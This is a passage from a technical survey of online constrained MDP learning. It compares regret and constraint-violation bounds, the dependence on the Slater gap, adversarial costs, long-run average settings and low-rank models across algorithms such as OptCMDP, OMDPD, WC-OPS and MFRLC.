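| OptCMDP | none | none | nothing |
| OptDual-CMDP | $1/\xi$ | none | upper bound on the multiplier |
| CPD-PO | $1/\xi$ | none | $\xi$ |
| Triple-Q | $1/\xi$ | zero once $K$ exceeds order $\xi^{-5}$ | nothing |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | $1/\xi$, fixed term $1/\xi^2$ | $1/\xi^2$ | cost of a strictly safe policy |
| OptPess-LP | $1/\xi$, fixed term $1/\xi^2$ | zero | a strictly safe policy |
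| FlexDOME | fixed term $\xi^{-9}$ | fixed term $\xi^{-9}$ | $\xi$ |

For the two OptPess methods, $\xi$ in this table stands for the slack of the known policy.

The factor $H/\xi$ can be far too pessimistic. If the limit in the two-action example falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the gap falls to 0.01 and $H/\xi$ rises to 100, but the optimal multiplier $\lambda^\star$ is still 1. In other problems, the multiplier is large when the gap is small. Suppose a careful action has reward 0 and cost 0.49, a hasty action has reward 1 and cost 0.51, and the limit is 0.5. The best policy plays each action half the time. The gap is 0.01, and raising the limit by 0.001 raises the best reward by 0.05, so $\lambda^\star = 50$.

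If the careful action has a cost of exactly 0.5, the gap $\xi$ is zero. Every multiplier of 100 or more is then optimal, so a multiplier method could still work if its cap were at least that high. But $H/\xi$ is infinite, so it can't be used to set the cap, and any safety margin makes the planning problem infeasible. A common example of a zero gap is a limit of zero on a non-negative cost.

### Positive-part bounds without a gap

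OptCMDP does not rely on the gap because its proof assumes only that some policy meets the limit. The same is true of two more recent algorithms, which also handle costs that change from episode to episode.

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, keep a multiplier-like account that only ever rises:

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{k-1} + c\,\big[\tilde V_d^{\pi_k} - \alpha\big]_+ .$$

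Here $\tilde V_d^{\pi_k}$ is the optimistic cost estimate and $c$ is a constant. The algorithm, OMDPD, penalizes each unit of excess cost at the rate $\beta e^{\beta\lambda_k}$, with $\beta$ of order $1/\sqrt K$, and does not reward slack. It updates the policy by optimistic mirror descent, a gradient method that uses the latest gradient as a prediction of the next one.

The best safe policy $\pi^\star$ has no excess under the optimistic estimates, so it never pays the charge. Comparing the learner with $\pi^\star$ gives an inequality of the form

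$$e^{\beta\lambda_K} - 1 + c\sum_{k=1}^K\big(\tilde V_r^{\pi^\star} - \tilde V_r^{\pi_k}\big) \le B\sqrt K\,\big(1 + \beta e^{\beta\lambda_K}\big),$$

where $B$ does not depend on $K$ except through logarithms. If $\beta \le 1/(2B\sqrt K)$, the exponential on the left is at least twice the one on the right. The sum of reward differences cannot fall below about $-HK$, so $e^{\beta\lambda_K}$ is at most of order $K$, and taking logarithms gives $\lambda_K$ of order $\sqrt K\ln K$. Dividing by $c$ bounds the total estimated excess, with slack counted as zero.

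Earlier multiplier proofs had to bound how much reward a learner can gain by violating the constraint, which requires a bound on $\lambda^\star$. With the exponential penalty, the crude bound $-HK$ is enough, because the logarithm turns a factor of $K$ into $\ln K$.

With high probability, regret and positive-part violation are both at most of order

$$\sqrt{SANH^3K} + S^2AH^3 + \sqrt{\mathcal C\,SAHK},$$

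up to logarithms and a fixed term $SAH$ in the regret. The constant $\mathcal C$ is the largest divergence between two occupancy measures, and keeping it finite may require a little smoothing. For $S = A = N = H = 10$, the leading term is $1{,}000\sqrt K$, compared with about $3{,}162\sqrt K$ for OptCMDP. The regret here is signed, though. Converting it to positive-part regret with the inequality $R_K^+ \le R_K + \lambda^\star P_K$ brings the multiplier back.

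The comparison table in Zhu and colleagues lists the 2020 work of Efroni and colleagues as requiring Slater's condition and bounding only signed violation. This is true of the two multiplier methods in that work but not of OptCMDP. For fixed random costs, OMDPD therefore improves the factors in an existing guarantee. It doesn't save much computation, since it solves two optimisation problems over all plausible occupancy measures in each episode.

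*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) drops the multiplier. Before each episode, its algorithm, WC-OPS, finds the set of occupancy measures that meet the limit under lowered cost estimates, then takes a small step towards higher reward within that set. The best safe policy is always in the set, as it is for OptCMDP, and the small steps let the algorithm handle rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes.

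For fixed random costs, WC-OPS has a positive-part violation bound of order $S H^2\sqrt{AK}$ in the notation used here, the same as OptCMDP's when every state can follow every other. Its signed regret bound is larger, of order $S^2H^3\sqrt{AK}$. An earlier method from the same group bounded regret and signed violation by the smaller of $\sqrt K/\rho^2$ and $K^{3/4}$, where $\rho$ is a version of the gap. For $\rho = 0.1$, the $\sqrt K/\rho^2$ bound is smaller only after 100 million episodes.

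Stradi and colleagues also ran WC-OPS on a synthetic problem with fixed random rewards and costs. WC-OPS had regret comparable to OptCMDP's and violated the constraint much less than either OptCMDP or OptPrimalDual-CMDP.

### When an adversary chooses the costs

The assumption that costs are drawn from a fixed distribution matters because it lets the learner predict future costs from past ones. According to Stradi and colleagues, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved in 2009 that with adversarial costs no learner can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation, even with one state, if the benchmark is the best fixed policy that meets the limit in hindsight. A variant of the two-action example shows why. In the first 5,000 of 10,000 episodes, fast costs 1 and slow costs 0. The adversary then either makes both actions free or makes fast cost 1 and slow cost 0.5. Suppose the learner plays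 fast $F$ times in the first half. If both actions become free, always playing fast meets the limit of 0.5 on average and earns 10,000, so the learner's regret is at least $5{,}000 - F$. In the other case, every episode in the second half costs at least 0.5, so the signed violation is at least $F - 2{,}500$. These two lower bounds add up to 2,500 whatever the learner does, and their sum grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

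OMDPD avoids the impossibility by using a weaker benchmark. Zhu and colleagues compare the learner only with policies that meet the limit in every episode. This excludes always playing fast, which breaks the limit in each of the first 5,000 episodes and makes up for it later. If both actions then have zero cost, the best policy that qualifies plays fast half the time and earns 5,000. In the other case, the only policy that qualifies is always playing slow, which earns nothing. OMDPD keeps its order $\sqrt K$ bounds on regret against this benchmark and on positive-part violation. The rewards must still follow a fixed distribution, and the learner must see the full cost table after each episode, including the costs of actions it did not take.

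WC-OPS requires feedback only on the costs of the actions it takes, but its benchmark is only $\rho/(1+\rho)$ times the best reward without any constraint, where $\rho$ is the margin by which the safest policy meets the limit in every episode, at every state and action it uses. In the example, if both actions come to have zero cost, $\rho = 0.5$ and the benchmark is a third of 10,000, while in the other case both $\rho$ and the benchmark are zero. The regret bound does not contain $\rho$, but when $\rho$ is small the benchmark is too low to guarantee much. For $\rho = 0.1$, it is 9% of the best unconstrained reward.

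The violation bound for adversarial costs is also weaker, because it covers only the signed total. WC-OPS keeps that total small by giving more weight to recent episodes in its cost estimates once the realised excess passes a threshold of order $\sqrt k$, which makes the planner react to the latest costs.

### Lower bounds on regret and violation

An unconstrained MDP is a CMDP whose limit is so high that no policy can exceed it. Every lower bound for ordinary reinforcement learning therefore applies to CMDPs, and on some problems any learner has regret of at least order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* matches this rate up to logarithmic factors if the planner solves its estimated problem accurately enough. OptCMDP's bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{NH}$.

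These hard problems give no lower bound on violation, because their constraint never binds. If the gap is positive, no lower bound on violation alone can grow with $K$, because searching for a safe policy first and then running OptPess-LP already keeps the sum of the positive parts of the violation constant in $K$.

If the gap is zero, violation must grow with $K$. Suppose one of $A$ actions has a random cost with mean 0.5, the others have slightly higher means, and the limit is 0.5. The learner knows everything except which action has mean 0.5. Because the limit equals the lowest mean, no policy has a negative excess, and the total excess is exactly the regret of a bandit learner that minimises cost. By the standard lower bound for bandits, this total is at least of order $\sqrt{AK}$ for a suitable difference between the means. OptCMDP's violation therefore grows with $K$ at the best possible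 rate for an algorithm that must also handle problems without a gap.

A similar argument shows how the violation depends on a small positive gap. Let the low-cost action have mean cost $0.5-\xi$ and the others $0.5+\xi$, with at least three actions. Finding the low-cost action takes on the order of $A/\xi^2$ episodes, and until then a typical episode has an excess of order $\xi$. The total is of order $A/\xi$, or about 1,000 for ten actions and a gap of 0.01, with constants set to 1. A learner that starts without a safe policy cannot avoid this. The search for a safe policy described earlier has the same dependence on the gap, since its forecast errors add up to order $SANH^4/\xi$ by the time it ends. The factor $\xi^{-9}$ for FlexDOME therefore comes from the method rather than the problem.

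The joint lower bound of Zhou and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows that either regret or signed violation must reach order $H\sqrt K$ on some problem. It also holds for positive-part violation, which is never smaller than signed violation. For long-run averages, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* cites Singh and colleagues in describing $\sqrt T$ as optimal when a learner controls both regret and violation.

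An "either/or" bound of this kind allows regret of order $\sqrt K$ together with constant violation, and learners can achieve both when the gap is positive. The worst-case dependence on $K$ therefore cannot be improved much for finite episodic problems. The dependence on other factors, such as $S$, $H$ and $1/\xi$, and the amount of computation could still be improved.

### The extra cost of meeting the limit exactly

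Lower bounds are more informative about the gap when the aim is one good policy at the end of training. Under relaxed feasibility, this policy may lose up to $\varepsilon$ in reward and exceed the limit by up to $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may lose $\varepsilon$ in reward but must not exceed the limit at all. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* gives the number of episodes that suffices in each case, up to logarithms:

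$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{strict: } \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\xi^2}.$$

For $S = A = H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, with constants set to 1, the relaxed version takes 100,000 episodes. The strict version takes 10 million if the gap is 1 and a billion if it is 0.1.

The careful and hasty actions from the start of this section show where the factor $1/\xi^2$ comes from. Their costs are $0.5-\xi$ and $0.5+\xi$, so reducing the expected cost by $\eta$ reduces the expected reward by $\eta/(2\xi)$. A learner that knows the costs only to within $\eta$ has to stay $\eta$ below the limit to be sure of meeting it, so it loses this much reward. To lose at most $\varepsilon$, it needs $\eta = 2\xi\varepsilon$, and hence on the order of $1/(4\xi^2\varepsilon^2)$ observations. For $\xi = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 250,000 observations, compared with about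 100 if the policy may exceed the limit by 0.1.

The general algorithm works the same way. It lowers the limit by $\xi\varepsilon/(2H)$ and then has to estimate costs to that accuracy. Lowering the limit reduces the best reward by at most $\varepsilon/2$. Replacing $\varepsilon$ by $\xi\varepsilon/(2H)$ in the relaxed bound gives the strict one, apart from a factor of 4. In the relaxed case the algorithm raises the limit by $\varepsilon/2$, which guarantees a gap of at least $\varepsilon/2$ in the loosened problem, whatever the true gap is. The multiplier can therefore be capped at order $H/\varepsilon$, and $\xi$ disappears from the bound.

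Both bounds have matching lower bounds. The lower bound for the relaxed case comes from unconstrained MDPs. The one for the strict case comes from a 2022 result by Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári for discounted problems with a simulator, which the 2026 paper translates to episodes. This lower bound also applies to learners without a simulator, because a simulator can always be used to generate episodes. Both lower bounds are worst-case results, so they don't conflict with Jiang and Ye's sample bound of order $1/\varepsilon$, which depends on how well separated the corners of the linear program are.

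Reaching these rates requires a more careful proof than OptCMDP's because the planner computes its forecasts from the same data as its transition estimates, so the errors in the two are correlated. The algorithm re-estimates transitions only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, and it rounds the multiplier to a grid. This leaves few enough possible forecasts for the proof to treat each one separately. The algorithm also requires a lot of computation. In each episode, the planner runs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^4$ multiplier updates inside the estimated model for the relaxed version and $H^6/(\xi^4\varepsilon^2)$ for the strict one. With the numbers above, that is 10,000 updates for the relaxed version and 10 billion for the strict version with a gap of 0.1.

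The algorithm returns a mixture of the policies from all episodes, and "strict" applies only to that mixture. An individual policy in it may still exceed the limit.

The strict version also needs more samples than the relaxed one in problems with very many states. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025) study discounted problems with $d$ known features and a simulator, and show how to turn any sufficiently accurate solver for unconstrained problems into one for CMDPs. If the solver and the policy evaluation have error at most $f$, the relaxed version loses at most $4f$ in reward. The strict version loses at most $16f$ times the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, divided by the gap. With an effective horizon of 10 and a gap of 1, that is $160f$. The number of samples rises from $d^2/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ for the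 relaxed version to $d^2/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\xi^2)$ for the strict one. Liu, Yang and Vaswani conjecture that the dependence on $d$, $\varepsilon$ and $\xi$ cannot be improved.

### Long-run averages

Some systems, such as a wireless transmitter that must keep its average delay low, run without resets. The limit then applies to the average cost per step over an infinite run. There are no per-episode violations to clip, and the results below bound the signed total of realised costs over $T$ steps.

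Many earlier guarantees assume that the agent keeps returning to the same states under every policy. Weak communication is a weaker assumption, requiring only that some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. The long-run frequencies that stationary policies can produce may then not form a convex set, so the usual linear program no longer describes them exactly. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) proves that strong duality still holds, because the set lacks only some boundary points of the linear program's polytope. Stationary policies can therefore get arbitrarily close to the constrained optimum. For any fixed Lagrange multiplier, some vertex of the polytope is optimal, and the set contains that vertex.

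One algorithm for problems with known linear features has regret and violation of order $T^{2/3}$, improving on the previous best bound of $T^{3/4}$ for an efficient method. It divides the run into stretches of $H$ steps and updates the multiplier after each one. Treating the stretches as independent causes a bounded error at each of the $T/H$ boundaries, for a total of order $T/H$. The multiplier can also be out of date for a whole stretch, which adds an error of order $\sqrt{HT}$. Setting $H = T^{1/3}$ makes both errors of order $T^{2/3}$.

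*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* reached $\sqrt T$ with an efficient algorithm in September 2026, for finitely many states. It removes the multiplier and makes the running signed violation $z$ part of the state. The reward for a step that changes the total from $z$ to $z'$ is

$$r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z'),$$

where $\Phi$ is zero for negative totals, grows quadratically up to $\sqrt T$ and then linearly. The added terms cancel along the run, so the learner maximises its total reward minus one final penalty $\Phi(z_{T+1})$. Without a changing multiplier there is no error of order $\sqrt{HT}$, and stretches of length $\sqrt T$ leave only $\sqrt T$ boundaries.

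This design relies on slack offsetting violations. Since $\Phi$ is zero for negative inputs, a learner with accumulated slack incurs no penalty for breaking the limit until it has used up the slack.

The assumptions are also strong. Rewards and costs must be deterministic, and the learner must know them, the Slater gap, and how much the optimal policy's long-run reward and cost totals vary with the starting state. An optimal stationary policy must exist, which weak communication does not guarantee with constraints. "Efficient" here means on the order of $S^2AT^{5/2}$ operations, or about $10^{13}$ for ten states, ten actions and 10,000 steps. Whether an efficient method can reach $\sqrt T$ with linear features is still open.

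### Models with unknown features

Linear CMDPs assume that someone has supplied the right features, as in the method for episode-wise safety described earlier. Low-rank CMDPs assume only that suitable features exist:

$$p(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu(s') \rangle,$$

with unknown vectors $\phi$ and $\mu$ of dimension $d$. The learner has to discover them from data, which requires trying actions at random. The published rates depend heavily on whether they count the harm done by these random actions.

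*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* gives bounds for discounted problems both with and without the learner's random actions counted. In round $k$ the learner mixes in random actions with probability $k^{-p}$. If these are not counted, regret and signed violation are of order $K^{1/2+p}$. Counting them adds a term of order $K^{1-p}$. The rate $\sqrt K$ therefore requires leaving them out and setting $p = 0$, which makes every exploratory action uniformly random throughout training. When they are counted, the best rate is $K^{3/4}$, at $p = 1/4$.

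For positive-part violation, a second algorithm in the paper raises the Lagrange multiplier on cost within each round until the resulting policy is safe under a pessimistic estimate. The multiplier cannot exceed $K^{1/4}$. Without exploratory actions, the violation bound has a leading term of order $\sqrt K/\xi$ and a further term of order $\xi^{-4}$. If total cost is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the gap $\xi$ is 0.01, the further term is $10^8$, ignoring constants, which exceeds the trivial bound $K$ for the first 100 million rounds.

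*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm, MFRLC, that never estimates the transition probabilities. Its regret and signed violation are of order $d^2H^3A^{3/2}K^{3/4}/\xi$, and it needs the gap as an input. For every run that the bounds cover, the learner makes $2H$ further runs to learn the features, so with ten steps per episode ($H = 10$) the violation bound covers one run in 21.

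| Result | Setting | Regret | Violation | Type of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | long-run average, known features | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | signed |
| *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* | long-run average, finitely many states | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | signed |
| *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* | exploratory actions not counted | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ | signed |
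| Same paper | exploratory actions counted | $K^{3/4}$ | $K^{3/4}$ | signed |
| Same paper | exploratory actions not counted | $K^{3/4}$ | $\sqrt K$ | positive-part |
| Same paper | exploratory actions counted | $K^{7/8}$ | $K^{7/8}$ | positive-part |
| MFRLC | exploratory runs not counted | $K^{3/4}$ | $K^{3/4}$ | signed |

Nobody knows how much of this slowdown is necessary. According to Liu and colleagues, there is no matching lower bound for online learning in low-rank models with unknown features, with or without constraints. For a learner on a real system, the rates that include exploration are the ones that matter, because a random action can cause a collision just as easily as a planned one.
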